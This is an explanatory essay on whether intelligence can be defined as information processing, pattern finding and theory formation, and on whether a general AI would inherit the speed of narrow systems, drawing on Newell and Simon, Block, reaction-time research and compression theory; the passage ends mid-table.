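# Intelligence as information processing, pattern finding and theory formation, and whether general AI shares the strengths of narrow systems

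## The two questions and the argument that joins them

In ordinary speech, intelligence is the mental ability people use to reason, learn and solve problems. No more exact definition is generally accepted. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions.

One proposed definition of intelligence is processing information, finding patterns and forming theories. Information processing means transforming inputs into outputs by operating on representations, in any physical material. A pattern is a regularity in data that lets us predict the data or describe them more briefly. A theory is an account of what produces the data, from which we can predict cases nobody has yet observed. Critics can ask whether this definition leaves out something essential, such as goals, efficient learning or judgement.

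The definition also bears on whether a general AI would have the speed, accuracy and scale of specialised machines, though this is a separate question that no definition of intelligence settles alone. Calculators and chess engines are far faster and more accurate than people at their own tasks. If intelligence consists in what computers already do so well, a computer with general intelligence might seem bound to surpass people at everything.

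### Narrow, expert and general systems

A narrow system, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that chess programs outperform people at chess but cannot apply that ability to anything else. Even the best of them could not navigate to city hall, and a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in plain view of its camera. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds that after even a small change in the context or specification, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

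An expert system, strictly speaking, is a program that applies rules its programmers obtained from human experts, so a calculator is narrow but is not an expert system. John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) gives the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that identified bacteria in a patient's blood and recommended a treatment. MYCIN outperformed medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits, which were severe. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events in time. McCarthy concluded that the usefulness of such systems depends on their users' common sense.

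A general system can do, or learn to do, tasks across many unrelated domains, and human beings are the usual example. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares people with two specialized animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither could survive in the other's environment. People have no instinct for either feat, yet they have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed.

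Generality comes in degrees. *Generative AI vs. AGI* says that unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources, and that humans are unlikely to have the most generality possible. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and ask whether humans are general at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point, noting that people cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. "General" therefore does not mean "human-level". A system could work in many domains and be worse or better than people in most of them.

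### The argument

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, has given a well-known popular version of the argument from the definition of intelligence to the superiority of general AI. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he assumes that intelligence is "a matter of information processing in physical systems". He adds that this is slightly more than an assumption, because many existing machines already have narrow intelligence at a superhuman level. In a later podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, he gave the example of a phone's calculator and concluded, "We will be immediately in the presence of superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He reasoned that to make an AI that was merely human-level, developers would need to "dumb down" the specific capacities that they had already built.

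With pattern finding and theory formation added to information processing, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is processing information, finding patterns and forming theories.
2. Computers can do these things faster than people and on a larger scale.
3. Narrow systems such as calculators and chess engines already show this, since they far outperform people at their own tasks.
4. A general AI would keep the speed, accuracy and scale of narrow systems while working across many unrelated domains.
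5. Therefore a general AI would outperform people generally.

Popular statements of the argument tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Harris's talk also contains a more modest argument that does not depend on this premise. If people keep improving their machines, and if human intelligence is far below the maximum, then some machine will eventually exceed it, by whatever means. The numbered argument has the stronger conclusion that a general AI would have the advantage from the start because it is a computer.

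The argument can fail because of how it defines intelligence. If processing information is enough for intelligence, then calculators are intelligent and it is easy to show that machines exceed people in intelligence, but that result has little to do with what most people mean by the word. If intelligence requires forming theories, the result would matter a great deal, but the calculator and the chess engine would no longer be evidence for it, because neither forms theories. A defender of the argument needs a single sense of "intelligence" that is loose enough to include the narrow systems and strict enough to make the conclusion interesting.

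It can also fail at the step from narrow systems to general ones. *could a digital intelligence be bad at math*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "profoundly strange" to assume that a general AI would have every skill that computers have. A calculator does arithmetic because engineers wired the operations into it. A digital mind that had to learn arithmetic, perhaps after learning unrelated things, might end up with a method as slow and convoluted as the human one. Harris's remark about dumbing down does not answer this objection, since developers can only remove a capacity that the system has. Several commenters replied that developers could connect the AI to a calculator, and another answered that people can use calculators too.

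A related mistake is to believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every narrow success counts as a step towards the general kind. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists this belief as a fallacy. Commentators called Deep Blue a step towards general intelligence, and later said the same of the language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus liked to quote his brother Stuart, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Language models have since become far broader than GPT-3 was, so some of these steps were real, but nobody achieved that breadth by extending a chess program.

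Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to weight all possible goals and environments to produce a single score, so the phrase "outperform people generally" needs care. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it is strong. On their view, the conclusion could be true of a long list of tasks and be checked task by task, but it would not place machines above people on a single scale of intelligence.

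### What a definition of intelligence is for

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people currently use a word, from working definitions, which prescribe a use for some purpose, such as setting the goal of a research project. A survey can establish a dictionary definition, but nobody can refute a working definition merely by showing that other people use the word differently. Some working definitions are still better than others, and Wang judges them by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up in 1950 for the concept of probability.

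A definition of intelligence should be close to ordinary usage. It must apply to an average human being without ruling out non-human intelligence. It must also exclude some computer programs, because otherwise "artificial intelligence" would be another name for computer science. Wang notes that most people do not call a conventional sorting or arithmetic program intelligent, even though it is useful.

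A definition of intelligence should be exact enough for us to decide which systems qualify, or to what degree. Wang therefore warns against defining intelligence with equally vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking". "Pattern" and "theory" have the same problem until someone defines them.

It should be fruitful, meaning that a researcher who adopts it should learn which features of the human mind an artificial system has to reproduce and which are irrelevant. Lastly, it should be as simple as the other requirements allow.

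These requirements conflict. In A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition*, Wang remarks that a more exact and simple definition is often less similar to the original word, while a theory that used the word as people ordinarily do would be too uncertain to be fruitful. Researchers weigh the four requirements differently, and the best they can do is compare candidates. Chen (2026) does this for six definitions, including IQ testing, reward optimisation and learning efficiency, in search of one that allows a fair comparison of people and machines. Wang himself defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A published reply, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts this as "a" definition but not as "the" definition, and objects that a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand it, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's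 own standard of exactness.

The If Anyone Builds It website, quoted above, defines intelligence by the work it does, namely prediction and steering. Its page *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* accepts that others may define the word differently elsewhere: "Words are just words." That is reasonable as long as an author keeps to the chosen sense throughout. The numbered argument is at risk because a reader can accept the first premise in a broad technical sense and then understand the conclusion in the everyday one.

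### McCarthy's doubt

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that the field needed a definition of intelligence. In a short note, *Defining intelligence* (December 1983), he called trying to define it "not very fruitful". He thought AI had to identify many intellectual mechanisms and analyse each separately. He listed tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience, communication and logical inference, along with non-monotonic inference, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Every program of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he was sure that others had yet to be discovered.

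The history of chess programs partly supports his view, since their designers did not need to agree on what intelligence is. If he is right that ability comes from particular mechanisms, a machine's success at chess is evidence about that machine's mechanisms, and a general AI would share the success only if it had those mechanisms or others as good.

But a list of mechanisms is not enough to decide whether a calculator is intelligent, or to rank a system that has three of them against a person who has others. Without some definition, the claim that a general AI would be more intelligent than people is neither true nor false. Wang shows that the answer depends on the definition. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines that exceed human intelligence are possible and perhaps inevitable, because the machines' set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the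 same. If intelligence is a set of principles of thought, a machine that follows them may outperform people on certain problems, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach. Wang adds that researchers who refuse to define intelligence still reveal a definition through their choice of goals and tests.

In the same note, McCarthy also tried "to say what intelligence is", describing an intelligent entity as good at understanding its situation and deciding what to do, given its goals. He deliberately left the key terms undefined, comparing them to the charmed quark, which physicists also do not define by a direct measurement. By 2007 he had defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He still thought there was no solid definition independent of human intelligence, because nobody could yet characterise in general which computational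 procedures should be called intelligent.

### Four test cases

Abstract definitions are easier to judge against particular systems, and four are especially useful.

A calculator, the simplest case, processes information faster than any person and with almost no errors. Harris counts this as intelligence in a "very narrow band", but on Wang's account of ordinary usage it is not intelligence at all. Any definition that requires only information processing will count a calculator as intelligent.

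A chess engine is a harder case, because people long regarded mastery of chess as a high point of the human intellect. McCarthy wrote that the chess programs of his day played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he estimated that beating a world champion by brute force took the ability to examine 200 million positions per second. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that an engine such as Stockfish steers in one narrow domain, regardless of how it does so. A definition of intelligence has to settle whether results are enough.

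Any acceptable definition must also include people. People read and calculate slowly, have very limited working memory and soon lose skills they don't practise. As the LessWrong post notes, children spend years learning operations that a hobbyist can build into a circuit in a weekend. So a general system can lack nearly all the strengths of a calculator.

The last is a current frontier language model, one of the most capable neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and then trained further to carry out tasks. It covers far more domains than any chess engine and runs on the same sort of hardware as a calculator, so it comes closer than anything else to a direct test of the fourth premise. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that exceed human performance on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or that answer a question perfectly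 in one wording and struggle with it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution against concluding that a system lacks general intelligence because it makes an obvious blunder, or that it has general intelligence because it scores high on an IQ test. A language model can also use tools by calling an outside program, such as a calculator or a chess engine, and using the result.

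## Intelligence as information processing

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon recalls that they first called their work "complex information processing", which he admits was a blander name than "artificial intelligence". Their Logic Theorist searched selectively for proofs of mathematical theorems. In *The Concept of Intelligence in AI*, Wachsmuth says the program was based on the view that a person behaving intelligently is an information-processing system, with memories, processors and control structures that work on data.

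### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) turned this view into a specific claim about which systems can be intelligent. The claim concerns physical symbol systems, which contain symbols and structures of symbols called expressions. The symbols can be physical marks of any kind. These systems also have processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

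An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. The system must also be able to create any expression and have practically unlimited room to store expressions. General-purpose computers come close to this description.

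The hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." It combines two claims:

- **Necessity:** any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- **Sufficiency:** any physical symbol system that is large enough can, with further organisation, show general intelligence.

They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that is as broad in scope as human action, suits the system's goals and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

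The sufficiency claim implies only that someone could organise a large enough physical symbol system to be intelligent. An office computer that runs a payroll is a physical symbol system, but the hypothesis does not imply that it is intelligent. The claim therefore does not support the idea that processing information is in itself intelligence.

Newell and Simon regarded the physical symbol system hypothesis as empirical, like the germ theory of disease. Their evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence was the growing range of tasks that programs could do. Their evidence that they are necessary came from psychology, where researchers wrote programs to imitate the steps people reported while thinking aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was as specific as a working program. That argument no longer holds, because neural networks are now such a rival.

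### Solving an equation

Newell and Simon illustrate intelligent processing with equations of the form AX + B = CX + D. Suppose that the input is 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. The program represents it as a structure with two sides, each containing a multiple of X and a constant, and it also represents the form of a solution, "X = some number". It then compares the two and removes the differences:

1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right, so the program subtracts 2X from both sides and gets 3X + 3 = 12.
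2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left, so it subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 3X = 9.
3. X has an unwanted coefficient, so it divides both sides by 3.

The output is X = 3, which makes both sides of the original equation equal 18.

A second program could try one number after another until both sides matched. It would also process information, turning an input into an output by operating on representations, and it would give the same answer, but Newell and Simon would not call it intelligent. The first program uses knowledge about equations (which changes leave the solution the same) and about its own progress (which differences remain). The intelligence must therefore lie in the kind of processing.

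For the same reason, Newell and Simon denied that the amount of search measures the amount of intelligence. Chess programs of the time could examine a million or more branches, while grandmasters seldom examined over a hundred. Another of their examples is the problem of whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program could try every arrangement, but a cleverer solver would notice that the missing corners are the same colour. Since every tile covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work. Deep Blue later showed that Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about brute force in chess, but winning by brute force is still different from solving a problem through an insight like the one about the colours.

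A system can solve a problem intelligently only if the problem has some regularity for it to detect. Newell and Simon observe that if the solutions were scattered at random, one system could be luckier than another at finding them but not more intelligent.

### Information without meaning

The mathematician Claude Shannon defined "information" precisely in the 1940s. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less probable messages carry more information. If eight answers to an equation are equally likely, each carries three bits, whether it is right or wrong. Newell and Simon recall that critics wanted to rename Shannon's work "the theory of selective information", because it concerned communication and selection, not meaning. We therefore cannot tell from a count of bits per second whether a machine is doing anything sensible.

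Designation supplies some of what is missing because it connects a symbol to a thing, but this connection can be very simple. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip's position represents the temperature, at least in the sense that it varies with the temperature and controls what the device does. A thermostat therefore processes information, as do a calculator and the neurons that run a lobster's digestion. Wachsmuth uses these neurons as an example of a simple mechanism with complex results, but he remarks that nobody can be smart or dumb at digesting.

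The physical symbol system hypothesis requires more than information processing. Thermostats and simple calculators do not qualify as physical symbol systems because they cannot build arbitrary expressions or store descriptions of their own processes. The hypothesis is much less strict if any signal counts as a symbol. The Wikipedia article *Physical symbol system* cites the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who wrote that on this reading, anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic would take it as given that physical symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. The hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that intelligence can exist in digital form.

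### Block's lookup-table machine

A definition of intelligence based on results might exclude thermostats. It would count a system as intelligent if its outputs are good enough, however it produces them. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The philosopher Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

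Block therefore improves the test before he attacks it. On the improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then describes a machine that has this capacity. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. The finished machine works like this:

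1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The questioner types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine's replies are always sensible, but it only matches and copies. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's chess is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it.

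Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, and he allows that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent. He admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" his machine lacks, but he suggests that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

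The machine is also a counterexample to the claim that information processing is sufficient for intelligence, because it processes information when it searches a list and copies out an entry.

#### Does it matter that the machine is impossible?

Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible replies is about the concept, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it.

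That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence by outputs, but not to someone who only uses outputs as evidence. No machine could store all those conversations, so one that replies sensibly through a long and unpredictable conversation must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. The same is true of language models, which have at most trillions of parameters. Short conversations are weaker evidence. Block points out that real people misread, get bored and ramble, so a small table combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as they do.

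The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested accommodating the objection by defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this definition concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He adds that people may fail the condition if it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, since human thought may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

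A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument requires the behaviour to differ somewhere from an intelligent person's, but the list contains a sensible continuation for every remark within the hour. The machine does fail after the hour, but Block notes that the programmers could prepare for any fixed length, and that no human could pass a five-hundred-year test either.

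### Processing speed and IQ

Block asks whether a system has thought or reason at all, while IQ tests measure differences among people who all have these abilities. One old theory attributes these differences to the speed of information processing. *Binet's Error* (2017) explains the theory by comparing people to computers that run much the same program, some with faster processors than others.

Psychologists test the theory with tasks that almost everyone can do correctly. In a simple reaction time test, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. In a choice reaction time test, the person presses whichever of several buttons matches the signal. In an inspection time test, the person typically sees two lines very briefly and says which is longer. The score is the shortest exposure at which the answers remain reliable. Shorter times go with higher IQ, so the correlations are negative.

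Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, report that the correlations between intelligence and reaction time in that review ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.4 for eight-choice reaction time. In their own study of 2,196 Scots aged around 30, 50 and 69, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.32 for simple reaction time and from −0.44 to −0.53 for a choice among four buttons. Pooled results from more than 4,100 people give a correlation of −0.30 between intelligence and inspection time, or −0.51 after correction for measurement error and other distortions.

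Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for 9%, and one of −0.5 for 25%. Speed and intelligence are therefore connected, but speed leaves most of the variation in IQ unexplained.

Part of the connection between intelligence and speed may come from time limits on the tests. Der and Deary used an intelligence test that allows ten minutes for 65 questions, and *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023) notes that many studies in the field use time limits. Without a time limit, the relationship can reverse. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023), participants with higher intelligence were faster on simple tests but took longer to reach correct solutions on hard problems.

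Researchers have also tried to measure the rate of processing in Shannon's sense. Reaction time rises with the number of choices, and the slope of this rise measures how long a person needs for each additional bit. If intelligence were the rate of processing bits, this slope should predict IQ best. Der and Deary report that the idea had some early support, but that average reaction times turned out to predict IQ better.

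A correlation also does not establish cause. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment to test whether increasing their speed would raise their intelligence. The nicotine shortened reaction times and sped up an electrical brain response, but intelligence test scores did not change. The result suggests that some property of the brain produces both speed and intelligence. However, a brief change from one drug cannot rule out that lifelong differences in speed affect how much people learn.

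Reaction times may not measure speed alone. *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) models each decision as a race between two counters, one gathering evidence for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The average of the two rates measures speed, and the difference between them measures efficiency, meaning how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant evidence. Someone with rates of 5 and 3 is faster than someone with rates of 3 and 1, but equally efficient.

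In samples of about 1,000 adults and 9,000 children, speed explained less than 1% of the differences in general cognitive ability. Efficiency explained about 20% when the task required people to keep earlier images in mind, and between 5% and 15% when it did not. These figures depend on the race model being roughly right, and researchers disagree about the terms. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024) uses "speed" for a measure that Weigard and colleagues think mainly reflects efficiency.

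Even a perfect correlation between speed and intelligence among people would not show that intelligence is speed. Human brains share the same basic organisation, so the studies compare faster and slower versions of one kind of system. We can't infer from them what speed would add to a system organised differently. A calculator, for example, has no general intelligence for its speed to improve.

### Could there be intelligence without information processing?

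Some critics deny that intelligent behaviour depends on operations on internal representations. One of their reasons is the frame problem, which Wachsmuth illustrates with a machine that describes the world as a set of logical statements. When Fred walks from a red kitchen to the bathroom, the machine can infer that Fred is now in the bathroom, but it cannot infer that the kitchen is still red unless someone has added a rule that walking does not change the colour of rooms. In a realistic world, the list of such rules would hardly ever be complete.

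An agent that can look at the kitchen does not need the rule. Researchers therefore design situated agents to rely on perception and action in the present situation instead of a full internal description. Proponents of embodied cognition go further and argue that the body and its surroundings do part of the work that symbolic researchers attributed to internal processing.

Dynamical accounts describe cognition as continuous change in variables that all influence one another, without separate steps of input, calculation and output. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's example is the governor of a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as it speeds up, they rise and close the valve that admits steam. The speed stays nearly constant, although no part of the device calculates a correction. Van Gelder argued that the governor does not represent anything and that cognition may work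 similarly.

Whether the governor is a counterexample depends on what counts as a representation. The angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed and controls the valve, just as the thermostat's strip varies with temperature and controls the heating. If that is enough for representation, the governor processes information. If a representation must be able to stand for absent things, the governor has none, but it cannot do anything that requires one. People plan journeys and prove theorems about objects they have never seen. Wachsmuth regards the ability to try out actions internally before performing them as essential to higher intelligence. The embodied and dynamical objections are therefore convincing for balance, grasping and steady control, but much less so for reasoning.

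Neural networks raise a different difficulty, because they seem to count against the necessity half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. They process information in long lists of numbers, and nobody designs them as symbol systems, yet language models now do arithmetic, write code and prove theorems. But in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the process that generates a network's representations with an equation for a symbolic structure, and found that the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. The result held for small networks and for large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. The networks may therefore have learned to be something close to symbol systems.

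*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that the success of language models vindicates architectures without built-in symbols, but also shows the power of natural language, which is itself a symbolic system. Whether neural networks need a symbol system is still disputed. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot explain why anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" unless the networks implement a symbol system. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) holds that nobody has met this challenge.

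Whichever side is right about symbols, neural networks transform inputs into outputs by operating on representations. Information processing is therefore plausibly necessary for general intelligence, if "representation" is defined broadly enough to cover both numbers in a network and activity in a brain. But thermostats also process information under that definition, so the condition cannot distinguish an intelligent system from almost any other device that responds to its surroundings.

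## Pattern finding as prediction and compression

A thermostat processes information but never learns from it. If the room turns cold at 3 a.m. every night, it turns the heating on no earlier on the hundredth night than on the first. The second part of the proposed definition, finding patterns, therefore excludes thermostats.

Predicting data and describing them more briefly go together, because both depend on finding a pattern. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives an example in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a question-and-answer page about the Hutter Prize, which he funds. The example is a sequence of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone to whom the digits look random can neither shorten the sequence nor predict the next digit, but recognising them as decimals of π makes both possible, because a short program that calculates π can replace the whole list and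 also produce digit 1,001.

### Code length

Under Shannon's formula, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, which is also its length in the best code. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the symbol that comes next, an ideal code based on its predictions uses −log₂ *p* bits for that symbol.

Without prediction, a file of 1,000 binary symbols takes 1,000 bits, one per symbol. If a predictor gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 every time, each symbol takes only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits, and the whole file takes about 152 bits.

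When this predictor is wrong, the symbol that occurs had a probability of only 0.1 and takes 3.32 bits to encode. If the predictor is right nine times out of ten, the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.469 bits per symbol, or 469 bits for the file. A predictor that is right equally often but always assigns its guess a probability of 0.99 needs about 677 bits, because each mistake now takes 6.64 bits. A short code therefore requires good predictions and a realistic estimate of how good they are.

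It may seem impossible to spend 0.152 bits on a symbol, since nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole file as one number:

1. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities.
2. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides it in the same way for the second symbol, and so on.
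3. At the end, the sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside the remaining interval.
4. The receiver runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and sees at each step which part contains the fraction.

After 1,000 correct predictions, each assigned probability 0.9, the interval is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ wide, or about 2⁻¹⁵², so picking out a number in it takes about 152 bits. Rounding adds less than two bits for the entire file.

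One can also turn a compressor into a predictor, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. One adds each possible next symbol to the file in turn and checks how much longer the compressed version becomes. A symbol that adds one bit gets a probability of 1/2, and one that adds three bits gets 1/8. They used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to generate the right half of an image from the left half. The result was very noisy. A language model's completion was also incoherent, but much less noisy.

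In the first and longest stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers adjust the network to reduce its loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next. Since −log *p* is also a token's code length, training a network to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

### The shortest possible description

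The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined the limit on how far a string can be compressed as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. This length is now called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million decimals of π have a low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

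Most strings have no pattern in this sense. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. For the same reason, any compressor that shortens some strings must lengthen others. In that sense, every pattern finder relies on an assumption about which patterns will turn up.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string. If a program could, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. But this longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be far below a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

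Ray Solomonoff applied the same idea to prediction in 1964. His method takes every predictor that can be written as a program, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), and mixes their predictions. This weighting is Solomonoff's prior. A 10-bit predictor gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit predictor about one in a million. After the sequence 010101, "keep alternating" and "alternate for six digits, then print zeros forever" fit equally well, but the first is shorter and so has more influence on the next prediction.

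Solomonoff's mixture includes each predictor *q* with weight 2^(−length of *q*), so the probability it assigns to any data is at least that weight times the probability that *q* assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's code for the data is longer than *q*'s by at most the length of *q*. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence extremely well, the mixture's code for that sequence is at most 1,000 bits longer than the program's, even if the sequence is a trillion symbols long. But the mixture, too, is uncomputable, because computing it would require running every program, including those that never finish.

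The minimum description length principle is a practical substitute. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, call it a computable application of Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's ideas. It recommends the model *M* that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data *D* with the model's help. Researchers can apply it because they search a limited family of models instead of all programs.

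Suppose that describing the predictor in the example above takes 50 bits. The total for the file is then 50 + 469 = 519 bits, down from 1,000. Good models lie between two extremes that, as Hutter points out, save nothing. One extreme is a model that stores the entire file, so the data needs no further bits but the model is as long as the file. The other is a model that treats all files as equally likely, which is very short but leaves the data at full length.

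This suggests that Block's lookup-table machine lacks "richness" because it contains no patterns. Its L(M) is as large as its list of conversations, so it doesn't compress them.

Everyday compressors use much simpler models. Gzip looks for repeated strings and gives shorter codes to more frequent symbols. Stronger programs feed the predictions of many statistical models, or of a neural network, into an arithmetic coder. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) encouraged entrants to use arithmetic coding or the closely related range coding. It limited memory to 8 gigabytes and required every entry to include its decompressor.

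### The Hutter Prize and the intelligence of file compressors

Hutter launched his prize in 2006 to encourage progress towards artificial general intelligence. He reasoned that intelligence is a slippery concept while "file sizes are hard numbers", according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Contestants now compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, without losing any data. The program must run within about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, and the size of the decompressor is added to that of the compressed file.

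To show why the task might need intelligence, Hutter removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and asks what it takes to restore them. Some are easy to guess by matching nearby strings. Others require English grammar or the concept of counting, and a few require knowledge of markup languages. He argues that if a program could restore as much as a person can, it should get credit for the same understanding.

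In 2019, before the current Hutter Prize contest began, the best result for enwik9 was 116,673,681 bytes. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size and 5% smaller than the 2019 result. Few people would call their program intelligent, and the contest rules allow an entry to fail on every file except enwik9.

Hutter expects most progress to come from compressors that learn rules from the data, since these would also do well on other texts. The prize winners so far show that a system can be excellent at compression without the abilities that made compression interesting. This does not refute Hutter's claim, which is about the best possible compressor.

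Queloz and Beckmann offer a good diagnosis of why compressing a text doesn't always help predict what it describes. Johannes Kepler compressed the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions by finding three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have compressed it by abbreviating recurring words. Those patterns are real, but they are in the notation, so they can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month. A zip program similarly predicts which strings will recur, but nothing about the subject of the text. Whether Kepler's kind of compression also explains anything is a separate question about theories.

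File compressors such as gzip find patterns, whereas a calculator only uses patterns in arithmetic that people found and engineers built into it. If finding patterns were enough for intelligence, gzip would be intelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence as pattern finding therefore has to add which patterns a system must find, or how many kinds.

### Language models as general compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict text had learned anything more general. They combined Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with arithmetic coding. They used this to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded English speech, in chunks of 2,048 bytes. They compared it with gzip, the image format PNG, the audio format FLAC, and a small network they had trained only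 on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
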